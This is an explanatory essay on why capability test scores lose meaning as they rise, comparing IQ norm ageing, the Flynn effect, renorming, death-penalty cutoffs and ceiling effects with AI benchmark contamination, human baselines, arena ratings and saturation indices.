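# Why capability tests lose meaning as scores rise: IQ norms, the Flynn effect and AI benchmarks

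## How a test score gets its meaning

An intelligence test is a set of questions and puzzles with a rule for turning the answers into a number, the intelligence quotient or IQ. Over the twentieth century, the average score rose by about three points a decade. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, and Giangrande, Womack and colleagues trace it again in *To g or Not to g?* (2026). Developers of artificial intelligence test their models in much the same way, with sets of tasks called benchmarks, but benchmark scores rise far faster. According to Ho, Denain and colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of release, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and nobody can reliably tell them apart.

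People tested in 1990 may have been more able than their grandparents, or they may only have been better at the kinds of puzzle that psychologists set. The same doubt applies to a language model that gains twenty points on a mathematics benchmark in half a year. Psychologists have worked on their version of the problem for decades and have good tools for it, but using them depends on being clear about what a test score is.

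### Raw scores and norm groups

A raw score is usually a count of right answers, and alone it means very little. Whether forty-six out of sixty is a good result depends on how hard the test is. The first intelligence testers used age to interpret scores. On the scale that Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon first published in France in 1905, a child who passed everything that six-year-olds usually pass, and nothing more, had a mental age of six. Lewis Terman's American version of 1916 divided mental age by real age and multiplied by 100 to get an intelligence "quotient". This works tolerably for children but badly for adults, since a forty-year-old does not normally solve twice as many problems as a twenty-year-old.

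Modern tests use the deviation IQ instead, which David Wechsler made popular from 1939 onwards. The publisher first gives the test to a norm group, a sample of people whose results become the yardstick for everyone who takes the test later (for children, the yardstick is the part of the sample of about the same age). An individual's score then depends on the distance from that group's average:

IQ = 100 + 15(x − M)/SD

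In this formula, x is the person's raw score, M is the norm group's average raw score, and SD is the group's standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose the norm group averaged 40 right answers with a standard deviation of 8. Someone with 46 right answers is 6/8, or 0.75, of a standard deviation above the average, and 15 × 0.75 is a little over 11, so their IQ is 111. If the norm group had averaged 43 with the same standard deviation, the same person with the same 46 right answers would have an IQ of 106.

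An IQ point is therefore a fraction of the spread of scores in a particular group of people. It is not a unit of ability as a centimetre is a unit of length, so the step from 100 to 115 may not take as much extra ability as the step from 115 to 130. The norm group's average is set to 100, so a rise in IQ is visible only when a later group takes a test scored against an earlier group's norms.

### Rank and content

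A deviation IQ ranks a person against a norm group but does not show what that person can do. Scores follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115, and an IQ of 130 is higher than roughly 98 percent of the norm group's scores.

During the Second World War, the American psychologist Robert Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews. Ranking them suited the purpose, because there were few places and the military wanted the best applicants. Glaser later took up programmed instruction, in which students work through a subject in small steps and teachers revise the material until nearly everyone masters it. Ranks are useless when nearly everyone scores near the top, even though the students have learned the subject. In 1963 he proposed relating each score to a clearly described skill or body of knowledge, which he called criterion-referenced measurement.

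In ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), James Popham, an education researcher who spent much of his career on the idea, gives the example of a spelling test. A class has spent the year on 250 hard words, and the test is a representative sample of them. If a pupil spells 90 percent of the sample correctly, a content-based reading is that the pupil has mastered about 90 percent of the list. A rank-based reading could place the same pupil at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on how well the norm group spelled. Popham insists that these are two ways of interpreting a score, not two kinds of test, since the same answers can support both.

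AI benchmarks nearly always report the percentage of tasks solved, which looks like a content-based score, and leaderboards then turn the percentages into ranks. A percentage can be read as a content-based score only if someone has described the domain and the questions represent it fairly. That is easy with a list of 250 spelling words. No such list exists for "mathematical reasoning", so a model that solves 90 percent of the problems in a mathematics benchmark has not shown that it can solve 90 percent of mathematics. Popham similarly complains that some American school standards cover domains so broad that teachers cannot act on the scores.

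### The general factor

Neither reading explains why a score went up. To explain that, psychologists need a theory of what produces the scores, and the oldest one is still the most widely used. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that children who got good grades in one school subject tended to get good grades in seemingly unrelated subjects. Similarly, people who do well on vocabulary tests tend to do well on arithmetic and visual puzzles. Spearman explained this pattern by proposing a general mental ability used in all mental work, along with many narrow abilities that each matter for one task.

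The general factor, or g, is the statistical form of that idea. It comes from factor analysis, a technique for finding a small number of unobserved variables that could account for the correlations among many observed ones. The technique doesn't establish that anything in the mind corresponds to g. Giangrande and colleagues warn against equating g with intelligence and point out that other theories fit the correlations about as well. In one of these, mutualism, separate abilities strengthen each other as a child develops, so they become correlated without a common cause.

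For the purpose of interpreting a rise in scores, the useful part is the equation that goes with the factor. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, set it out for the subtests of an intelligence test, such as vocabulary or arithmetic. In words, a person's score on a subtest is

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

"Ability" is the person's standing on the common factor. The loading is how strongly scores on this subtest depend on that factor. The intercept is the expected score of a person at the zero point of the ability scale, which researchers often set at the average of one group. The error term covers everything else, including luck and any skill that matters only for this subtest.

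Under the equation, the same gain can arise in two different ways. Suppose a battery has three subtests with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and every score is in standard deviations. People's ability might rise by half a standard deviation, or it might stay the same while only the intercept of the matrix-puzzle subtest rises, perhaps because such puzzles have become a common pastime.

| Subtest | Loading | Gain if ability rises by 0.5 | Gain if only the matrix intercept rises by 0.4 |
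|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix puzzles | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Vocabulary | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Digit memory | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 |

A psychologist who had given people only the matrix puzzles could not tell these histories apart. With all three subtests it is easy, because a gain in ability should raise scores on every subtest in proportion to its loading. Wicherts and Dolan's method relies on this proportionality. If a subtest gains more or less than its loading implies, a change in the common factor cannot be the whole reason. Measurement invariance is the condition that people of equal ability get the same expected score, whatever their group or generation. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, found that it failed across generations in the data they examined.

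A rise in an intercept can reflect a real difference. In studies of the Wechsler adult test in Spain and the Netherlands, men had a higher intercept than women on the Information subtest, which asks for general knowledge, while the two sexes did not differ significantly on the broader verbal factor. The men may have known more of the facts tested. Wicherts and Dolan explain that this is a true difference if the subtest is used to measure general knowledge, but bias if it is used as one sign of general verbal ability. Similarly, if a developer trains a model hard on one sort of programming task and its score rises, the model may well be better at that sort of task. The score becomes misleading when the developer presents the gain as a gain in programming as a whole, or in intelligence.

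### Single questions: item response theory

The one-factor equation applies to whole subtests. Item response theory is a family of models that do a similar job for single questions, which testers call items. The version that matters most here has two parameters for each question, and it gives the probability P that a test-taker answers correctly:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A test-taker's ability is θ (theta), and a question's difficulty, b, is measured on the same scale. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. Discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance changes as ability passes the difficulty. When discrimination is near zero, the question hardly separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. With a = 1, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73 percent of the time and one a unit below it succeeds 27 percent of the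 time. With a = 2, the figures are 88 and 12 percent, so the question separates the two much better.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues applied this formula to AI, using the published results of 102 language models on six benchmarks to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination. Many of the questions with low discrimination turned out to have wrong answer keys, because being stronger doesn't help a model match a wrong answer. Plain accuracy counts these questions as much as any other, while an ability estimate gives them less weight. Because the difficulties are known, two models can also answer different questions and still get scores on the same scale. The researchers then tried the method on partly trained versions of six other models. Ability estimates from one benchmark predicted a model's rank on a second benchmark of the same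 skill better than accuracy did.

The two formulas correspond closely: a question's discrimination matches a loading, and its difficulty matches an intercept with the sign reversed. A question that becomes easier for one group at equal ability is therefore the small-scale version of a subtest whose intercept has risen. If a model's success rate on a set of questions with a = 1 rises from 50 to 73 percent, its ability may have risen by one unit. Or the questions may have become one unit easier for it, for instance because its new training data contained close variants of them. The formula fits both explanations equally well on those questions alone. Harder questions, and new ones that depend on the same ability, can distinguish the two, because a real rise in θ raises the odds of success on all of them.

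Item response theory also gives only a relative measure of ability. The formula uses only the difference between θ and b, so adding five to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and someone has to choose where zero is. Ho and colleagues, who use a closely related equation for whole benchmarks, set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language puzzles.

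### What an AI benchmark is

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) gives a fuller definition, adapted from one by the AI researcher Deborah Raji and her colleagues: one or more test datasets, combined with measures of performance, that represent some task or ability and that a community of researchers has adopted as a common basis for comparing models. The word comes from surveying, where a bench mark was a physical mark used as a reference point for measuring elevations.

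The weak point of the arrangement is the claim that the dataset represents an ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so a good score on a set of mathematics problems is reported as "mathematical reasoning". *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) argues that no dataset can measure general capability, just as no museum can hold everything in the world. This seems right as an objection to inferring general capability from a single benchmark. It has less force against the approach of psychologists, who never treat one subtest as a measure of the whole of intelligence and instead look at how scores on many different subtests correlate.

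It is less certain that this approach carries over to AI, partly because AI models are not a random sample from any population. A norm group of ten-year-olds represents the ten-year-olds of a country, but language models have no comparable population. A company can release five variants of one model in an afternoon, which would shift any "average model". Factor analysis also needs a population. As *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes, it also assumes that loadings are the same for every test-taker, which is doubtful for models with different designs and training data. Another difficulty is that models vary enormously in size, and larger ones tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns found that a standard factor analysis of leaderboard results produced a dominant factor that looked like a proxy for model size. Estimates of difficulty and discrimination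 raise a related concern, since they too depend on which models were included.

The other difference is that developers can train a model towards the test. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) compares this to coaching people for IQ tests, which improves their performance on the practised parts and makes the test a worse predictor of how they will do on other tasks. But a coach has only a few weeks with a pupil who is already educated, whereas an AI developer chooses all of the model's training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two cases. A developer may optimise for a benchmark without using its questions, for example by writing similar examples or tuning the model to the expected answer format. Or the test questions may get into the training data, in which case the score partly reflects recall.

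The same paper reports a check on how far scores depend on familiar tasks. Two models attempted 89 programming tasks from a known benchmark, then versions with small changes to the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8 to 62.5 percent, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell 15.8 points, from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. These drops are only a rough measure of test-specific skill. The altered tasks may be harder in themselves, which would make the drops overstate that skill. They also closely resemble the originals, so familiarity may have helped on them too, which would make the drops understate it. Both models still solved more than 60 percent of the altered tasks, and Kimi stayed ahead, though its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5.

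## How norms go out of date and what renorming repairs

A deviation IQ is calculated by comparing a person's test score with the average and standard deviation of a norm group. The publisher measures both before releasing a new edition, and psychologists then use them for ten or twenty years. If people get better at the test in the meantime, their IQs rise even if their standing relative to their contemporaries stays the same.

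*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) reports that researchers noticed rising scores in the middle of the twentieth century but mostly attributed them to sampling error or statistical artefacts. The rise was easy to miss because each new edition of a test resets the average to 100.

### Flynn's method

In *The Mean IQ of Americans* (1984), James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, found a way to recover the lost information. Publishers of a new test usually give it to some people who also take an old one, to check that the two tests rank people similarly. Flynn used these studies to compare the two tests' norm groups.

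Suppose some children average 108 on an edition with norms from 1947 and, a few weeks later, 100 on an edition with norms from 1972. They cannot have lost eight points of ability that quickly, so the difference must come from the norms. The children are level with the 1972 norm group, so that group would also have averaged about 108 on the 1947 norms. That is a rise of eight points in 25 years, or 0.32 points a year. The calculation uses the dates when the publisher tested the norm groups, which can be some years before publication.

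The inference has a few weak points. People do better on the second test they take because of practice, so good studies give half the group the old test first and the other half the new one. A publisher may also recruit an unusually able norm group, which makes the new test look harder and can be mistaken for a gain between generations. Finally, the composition of norm groups has changed. The American groups of 1932 and 1947 included only white people, so Flynn had to adjust the later norms to make them comparable.

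Using many pairs of tests reduces the risk that one unusual norm group distorts the result. Flynn combined 73 studies with about 7,500 participants aged 2 to 48. Every norm group for the Stanford-Binet and Wechsler tests from 1932 to 1978 set a higher standard than the one before it. The total gain over those 46 years was 13.8 IQ points, or 0.3 a year.

### How fast norms age

Thirty years later, Trahan and colleagues pooled this kind of evidence in *The Flynn Effect* (2014), a meta-analysis of 285 studies in which the same people took two tests with norms of different ages. The average gain was 2.31 points a decade. For Stanford-Binet and Wechsler tests with norms from 1972 or later, the gain was 2.93 points, close to Flynn's figure, and the researchers saw no sign that it was shrinking.

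Pietschnig and Voracek analyzed a wider range of data, covering 271 samples and almost four million people from 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. They found an overall gain of 2.8 IQ points a decade, but the gain differs a good deal by type of ability. Fluid tests measure reasoning that needs little prior knowledge, such as continuing a series of numbers, while crystallized tests measure knowledge, such as the meanings of words.

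| Type of test | Gain per decade, in IQ points | Error of 20-year-old norms |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Spatial | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Full-scale (a mixture) | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Crystallized | 2.1 | 4.2 |

The last column, which is twice the one before it, shows that the norms for different parts of a test battery go out of date at different rates. On norms from twenty years ago, a person of average ability would appear noticeably better at reasoning than at vocabulary. A psychologist who took that profile at face value would mistake an effect of the old norms for a difference in the person's abilities.

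The gains also varied over time. Pietschnig and Voracek found that they were fast between the world wars, slow during the second, and slower again in recent decades. After 1987, crystallized scores rose by only 0.04 points a year, while fluid scores rose by 0.22. Trahan and colleagues saw no slowdown, but they drew their conclusion from one family of tests, while Pietschnig and Voracek used many tests from many countries.

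In the United States, the usual correction is still to subtract 0.3 points for every year since the publisher collected the norms. The AAIDD, the professional body for intellectual disability, recommends it for diagnosis. Someone who scores 74 on a test with 20-year-old norms would lose 20 × 0.3 = 6 points, for a corrected score of 68. A common cutoff for intellectual disability is 70, two standard deviations below the average, so the correction moves this person below the cutoff. With the 2.31 points a decade that Trahan and colleagues found across all their studies, the corrected score would be 69.4, still below the cutoff. Any rate under 2 points a decade would leave the person above it.

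This correction applies an average to an individual, and it is least certain for low scores, where it matters most. Platt and colleagues (2019) studied more than 10,000 American adolescents on a test of nonverbal reasoning and found that scores had risen by 3.5 points a decade among those with IQs of 130 or more but had fallen by 4.9 points among those at 70 or below. Adding points to low scores would be more accurate than subtracting them if this pattern were general, but it probably isn't. Trahan and colleagues found no significant difference by ability level, and in a small study of 49 adults with low IQs, the gap between two editions of the Wechsler adult test was about the same as for everybody else.

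### Slow rise, sudden drop

Average scores on an IQ test start at 100, rise by a few points over the following years, and fall back when psychologists switch to a new edition. The Wechsler test for children, the WISC, appeared in 1949, with new editions in 1974, 1991, 2003 and 2014. Suppose three children each rank around the third percentile for their age. If average scores rise by 0.3 points a year, a child tested on fresh norms in the mid-1970s would score 72, one tested on the same norms at the end of the 1980s would score about 77, and one tested on the next edition would score 72 again.

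School records show the same pattern. American schools must reassess pupils in special education at least once every three years, so many of them take one edition of an IQ test and later its successor. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* uses such records from nine school districts. Across all the children, IQ did not change significantly between assessments. But those who took the same edition again gained very slightly, while those who moved to a newer edition dropped substantially. Someone who saw only the drops might have concluded that special education was harming these children.

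The latest drop is much smaller than the earlier ones. The fifth edition of the Wechsler adult test, the WAIS-5, came out in August 2024, sixteen years after the fourth. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, applied Flynn's method to the publisher's own data. A group of 186 people aged 16 to 90 took both editions, about a month apart and in balanced order. They averaged 101.6 on the old norms and 99.7 on the new ones, a gap of 1.9 points over sixteen years, or 1.2 points a decade. When the fourth edition replaced the third, 240 people averaged 102.9 on the old edition and 100.0 on the new one, or 2.6 points a decade.

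Chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The two editions correlate at 0.92, which implies a sampling error for the gap of roughly a little under one point either way, while the traditional rate would have produced a gap of four to five points. A better objection is that the test changed. The full-scale IQ now combines seven subtests instead of ten, and working memory and processing speed make up 29 percent of it instead of 40. Because scores for different abilities rise at different rates, the new mix could shrink the gap on its own.

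Trudel, Winter and Kaufman (2025) looked at the parts separately in *Digging In*, and their results mostly answer this objection. Among the adults, all five of the broad abilities the test reports gained between 1.0 and 1.7 points a decade, so no weighting of them would give the old figure of 3. Some subtests, mainly those that involve reasoning, did keep up the old pace. Similarities, which asks what two things have in common, gained 2.8, and matrix puzzles gained 2.2. General knowledge fell by 0.3.

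A second group, 98 sixteen-year-olds who took the WAIS-5 and the 2014 children's test, also gained 1.2 points a decade overall. Their fluid reasoning scores rose by 3.0 points, while verbal comprehension fell by 1.2 and working memory by 1.8. Both falls could be due to chance in so small a group. The match between the two groups' overall gains is still only limited reassurance, because the adults and teenagers often gained most on different subtests.

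### Who gets a diagnosis

Old norms do the most damage at a cutoff. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of people score below 70 on fresh norms. Once the norms are five points out of date, a person who would score 65 on fresh norms scores 70, so only about 1 percent of people fall below the cutoff. More than half of those who would have met the IQ criterion no longer do, even though the population's needs have not changed. They meet it again when a new edition updates the norms.

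In *The Flynn Effect and U.S. Policies* (2003), Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci studied the effect of renorming using special-education records from nine sites across the United States. They concentrated on pupils near the cutoff, in what psychologists then called the borderline and mildly retarded ranges. Pupils who moved to a renormed test lost 5.6 points on average and were more likely to receive a diagnosis than similar pupils who took the same edition again. Whether a child qualified for extra help therefore depended partly on how recently the test had been renormed.

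The American Psychological Association's ethics code bars psychologists from basing decisions on test results that are outdated for the purpose. *Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI)* cites the code in discussing a personality test with ageing norms. The code doesn't set an age at which norms become outdated, and the effect of outdated norms on a person depends on how close that person's score is to a cutoff.

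### The death penalty

The highest-stakes IQ cutoff is in American criminal law. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that executing people with intellectual disabilities is unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), the Court left the definition to the states but referred to three clinical criteria: intellectual functioning well below average, serious limitations in everyday skills, and onset before age 18. Many states defined the first criterion as an IQ of about 70 or below.

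Norms that inflate a score by six points can therefore contribute to someone's execution, and defence lawyers soon began to raise the Flynn effect. Courts have treated it inconsistently, so Winter and colleagues oversimplify when they write that courts have typically applied the correction. A federal appeals court ordered a lower court to consider the effect in *Walker v. True* (2005). But in *Ex parte Cathey* (2014), the highest criminal court in Texas held that judges may consider it without subtracting points from anyone's score.

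In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a rigid IQ cutoff of 70, ruling that courts must allow for a test's standard error of measurement, which is the amount a person's score would vary by chance from one sitting to another. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Court accordingly read a score of 74 as a range from 69 to 79. Allowing for this error does not correct for old norms, because the range extends equally far in both directions while old norms inflate every score. If the 74 came from norms that were 20 years old, the whole range would have to move down by six points, to between 63 and 73.

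The point has received little attention. None of the opinions in the most recent case, *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), mentions the Flynn effect. An Alabama court sentenced Joseph Clifton Smith to death for a murder in 1997. His scores on five IQ tests were 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. A federal court called it a close case, considered evidence about his daily life and found him intellectually disabled. The US Supreme Court was to decide how judges should weigh several IQ scores together, but on 21 May 2026 it dismissed the case without deciding, which left the ruling in Smith's favour in place.

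Justice Samuel Alito argues in his dissent that a person's higher scores are likely to be more accurate, since tiredness, anxiety or lack of effort can lower a score, while there is "no reason why" a score would overestimate someone's intelligence. His point about low scores is sensible, particularly for defendants with a motive to do badly, but he is wrong about overestimates. Old norms can inflate a score, and so can practice. Winter and colleagues report that people under 70 gain 3.7 points on average when they retake the WAIS-5 within about a month.

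Alito also recommends combining a defendant's scores, for instance by taking the median or by calculating a composite with a narrower margin of error. Combining scores reduces the effect of luck but not the inflation they share, and the narrower margin makes a biased result look more certain. To combine scores soundly, a court would first have to correct each one for the age of that test's norms.

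The smaller gain on the WAIS-5 complicates the correction too. Winter and colleagues describe a man on death row, under the pseudonym Jerome D., who scored 80 on the WAIS-IV in 2024, when its norms were 16.5 years old. His state's IQ criterion was a corrected score of 75 or less. Subtracting the usual 3 points a decade gave 75, so he met it. Subtracting 1.2 points a decade, the WAIS-5 rate, would have given 78, which was too high.

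Winter and colleagues conclude that courts and professional bodies should reconsider the standard correction. That seems right for recent WAIS-IV results, since the 1.9-point gap directly measures how outdated those norms were. But it is no reason to apply the lower rate to older tests. A 1995 score based on 1978 norms was too high by whatever Americans had gained between those years, and the evidence for that period still points to about three points a decade.

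### Fifty states above average

Norms can also mislead about whole populations. In 1987 John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, noticed that his state reported above-average results on a national school achievement test, despite its poverty and low standing on other measures of education. He wrote to the other states and found that all fifty reported elementary-school results above the national average.

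This is possible because "the national average" meant the average of a norm group tested several years earlier. Suppose achievement across the country rises by a fifth of a standard deviation after the publisher collects its norms. Today's median pupil will then score at the 58th percentile of the norm group, and a state somewhat below today's average can still truthfully report that it is above the norm. Robert Linn and colleagues largely confirmed Cannell's claim in 1990 and named old norms as one cause. Another was that teachers knew the tests and taught to them, which new norms alone would not have fixed.

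### What renorming hides

Renorming restores a deviation IQ to its intended meaning, a person's rank among their contemporaries, which is usually what matters for diagnosis and school places. But it also resets the average to 100 by definition, so the average can't show how the population has changed.

*The secular trend of intelligence test scores* uses Danish army records to place young men born between 1940 and 2000 on a single scale, where those born in 1940 average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. The average rose to 108.9 for men born in 1980 and then declined. If the army had renormed its test for every birth year, each group would have averaged 100, and neither the rise nor the decline would have been visible.

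Renorming would also have hidden a change in the spread of scores. Men born in 1980 had scores closer together than their predecessors', with a standard deviation of only 12.2. A man born that year who scored 100 on the 1940 scale was 8.9 points below his contemporaries' average, or 0.73 of their standard deviation. On new norms his IQ would be 89, because renorming rescales the standard deviation to 15.

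Keeping the old norms shows that scores have changed but doesn't explain why. Danish scores dropped by a full point between men born in 1991 and men born in 1992, just when the army moved the test from paper to computer. The new format may therefore have caused part of the later decline.

### Human baselines for AI

AI benchmarks have no norm group in the strict sense, so developers and journalists often compare a model's score with a human baseline, the score of people who attempted the same tasks. This baseline resembles a set of norms that nobody renews, because the benchmark's creators measure it once and every later model is compared with it.

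A human baseline for an AI benchmark depends far more on who was tested than on how long ago. Even at 0.3 IQ points a year, people improve by only a fiftieth of a standard deviation annually, which is negligible beside the pace of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, in 2020. Crowd workers without special training answered 34.5 percent of the questions correctly, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers did not test a group of experts. They estimated expert performance at 89.8 percent, using the results of strong candidates in real examinations where they had them and educated guesses where they didn't. A model that scored 70 percent therefore did about twice as well as the crowd workers but well below the estimate for experts.

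Human baselines are also often tiny. For MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021, six people each attempted 20 problems. A computer science doctoral student who did not much like mathematics solved 40 percent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90 percent. These scores give a useful sense of the difficulty, but 18 right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 70 and 97 percent. The WAIS-5 norm group, by comparison, had 2,020 people, whom the publisher matched to the census by age, sex, ethnicity, education and region.

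In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues examined 115 human baselines. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims that a model is "super-human". They recommend that researchers decide which population the baseline should represent, recruit enough people from it, give them the same task and instructions as the model, and report their methods. Test publishers adopted largely the same approach long ago.

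Even a large, proper norm group can be the wrong one. *Challenging existing Raven's norms based on children attending government schools in India* argues that the existing Indian norms for a well-known puzzle test are unfit for most Indian children because they do not reflect the background of pupils at government schools. Those norms would mislead even if they were new. A baseline from bored crowd workers would also mislead if the claim is about doctors or programmers. If the reference group is weak enough, every model can score above average, much as every state did in 1987.

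Renewing a human baseline has also become harder. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that between 33 and 46 percent of crowd workers on a summarising task used a language model to do it. A new baseline that researchers collect online without supervision may therefore partly measure AI performance.

### Rankings against other models

The other common reference group is the rest of the field. On LMArena, a public website that began as Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings with a formula close to the one used in chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of votes for A, leaving ties aside, is

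P = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64 percent of the time. As in item response theory, only differences count, so if every developer improved its models by the same amount, the gaps and the ranking would not change. A model's rank is like an IQ score based on norms renewed weekly. It is useful for choosing a model today, but a fall from third place to twentieth does not mean that the model has become worse, and a developer that holds first place for two years may have improved its models enormously.

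AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists because, if they keep a language model's files, they can give the same unchanged model a new benchmark years later. Flynn could not give a modern test to the ten-year-olds of 1932, so he had to reconstruct their level indirectly. If the old model stays in the comparison with its rating held constant, the ratings of newer models show how far the field has moved as well as which model is ahead. Researchers can also adapt Flynn's design by giving an old benchmark and a new one to the same set of unchanged models, which provides a basis for linking the two. Both methods require old models to remain available, but companies regularly withdraw models that they offer only through their own servers. They also sometimes update a model without changing its name, and it can then no longer serve as a fixed reference.

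## How a test loses the power to tell top scorers apart

If a test has become so easy that five people all answer 60 out of 60 questions correctly, it can't show which of them is best. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect, and neither fresh norms nor a fixed reference model fixes it. It begins well before anyone gets a perfect score, because as test-takers improve, the questions gradually stop telling them apart.

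### The information in one question

In item response theory, the chance P of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and on the question's difficulty b and discrimination a. The same model gives the question's information, which measures how much a single answer narrows down the estimate of ability:

I = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5, so a question is most informative about someone whose ability equals its difficulty. When P is close to 1, the product is close to zero. Almost everybody at that level answers correctly, so one more right answer barely changes the estimate of their ability.

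On a question with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a test-taker of ability 0 has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and the information is 2.25 × 0.25, or about 0.56. A test-taker of ability 3 has a 98.9 percent chance, and the information is 0.024. The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. A hundred such questions therefore give a standard error of 0.13 at ability 0 and 0.64 at ability 3. Matching the precision at ability 0 would take about 23 times as many questions at ability 3.

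The percentage of right answers hides this loss. On the same hundred questions, an increase in ability from 0 to 1 raises the expected score from 50 to 82. The same increase from 3 to 4 raises it only from 98.9 to 99.8, which would look like almost no progress on a leaderboard.

Higher discrimination (a) doesn't keep a question useful for longer as test takers improve, because it concentrates the question's information near its difficulty. For a question of difficulty 0, raising a from 1.5 to 3 makes it four times as informative at ability 0, but at ability 3 its information is only 0.001. A mediocre question of the same difficulty, with a = 0.5, still provides 0.037 there.

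The remedy is to give strong test-takers hard questions. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a language model that improves steadily as it trains and is tested on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most likely continuation of a short text. The most informative questions were very easy at the start of training and very difficult at the end. Their method picks each new question to suit the current estimate of the model's ability, as some computerised exams do for people. With 50 questions per benchmark, the rank correlation between a model's progress through training and its score was 0.86, compared with 0.62 for an earlier way of choosing 50 questions.

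Adaptive selection works only if the benchmark contains hard questions to select. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 5,255 questions from eight benchmarks and notes that many add little information, because nearly every model passes the easy ones and fails the difficult ones. If every model passes a question, the data cannot show how easy it is, and the estimated difficulty drifts towards minus infinity. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) finds that the share of questions estimated to give almost no information about a model is largest for the weakest and strongest models.

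The formula counts only whether an answer is right, but a right answer can contain more information than that. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment with questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. A language model compared pairs of correct solutions, including the reasoning, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how new models would do on harder questions. For 16 new models, the squared error was 5.3 times smaller than when they assumed that each model would match the average of its predecessors. But the method is not yet dependable. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat that assumption in four of the ten periods the researchers tried, and it underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

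### Raven's matrices run out of room

The best-known example of a ceiling in intelligence testing is Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, which the British psychologist John Raven published in 1938. In each of its 60 puzzles, the test-taker chooses the piece that completes a pattern. Raven designed the test to cover nearly the whole range of ability, but scores on it rose even faster than on most other tests. In the 1992 British norms, the average young adult solved more than 50 puzzles.

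Suppose the norm group for a test averages 52 out of 60, with a standard deviation of 5. That leaves only eight points above the average to separate the entire upper half of the population. A perfect score converts to an IQ of 100 + 15 × 8/5 = 124, and nobody can score higher, however able they are. A single careless mistake lowers the result by three IQ points.

A ceiling also distorts the record of gains between generations. People who solve 58 puzzles can gain two points at most, while people who solve 35 can gain ten. Even if everyone's ability rose by the same amount, the gains would seem concentrated among low scorers, and the average would seem to level off.

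Raven had produced a separate Advanced version in the 1940s for people at the top of the range, but the standard test was becoming less useful for above-average adults too. The Plus version of 1998 kept 60 puzzles but replaced some of the easier ones with harder ones, to restore the original's spread of scores among able teenagers and adults. In 2018 the publisher Pearson released Raven's 2, with new puzzles and norms for ages 4 to 90. Harder puzzles help separate top scorers, but 45 right answers on the Plus version is a better result than 45 on the original, so the old and new scores have to be put on a common scale before anyone can compare them.

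### An index of saturation

The Standard Progressive Matrices took about half a century to fill up. AI benchmarks fill up so quickly that researchers have tried to measure how far the process has gone. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose an index that compares the gap between the first and the fifth model on a leaderboard with the gap that chance could produce. If those two models solve fractions s₁ and s₅ of the questions, the calculation is

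SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/m]

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, R is the gap divided by SE, and S is the saturation index. S is 1 when the models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. The researchers call an S of 0.7 or more high and an S of 0.9 or more very high.

Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of questions, n, where a textbook formula would use n itself. A benchmark with 1,000 questions therefore counts as if it had about 32. They do this because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest ones would hardly ever count as saturated.

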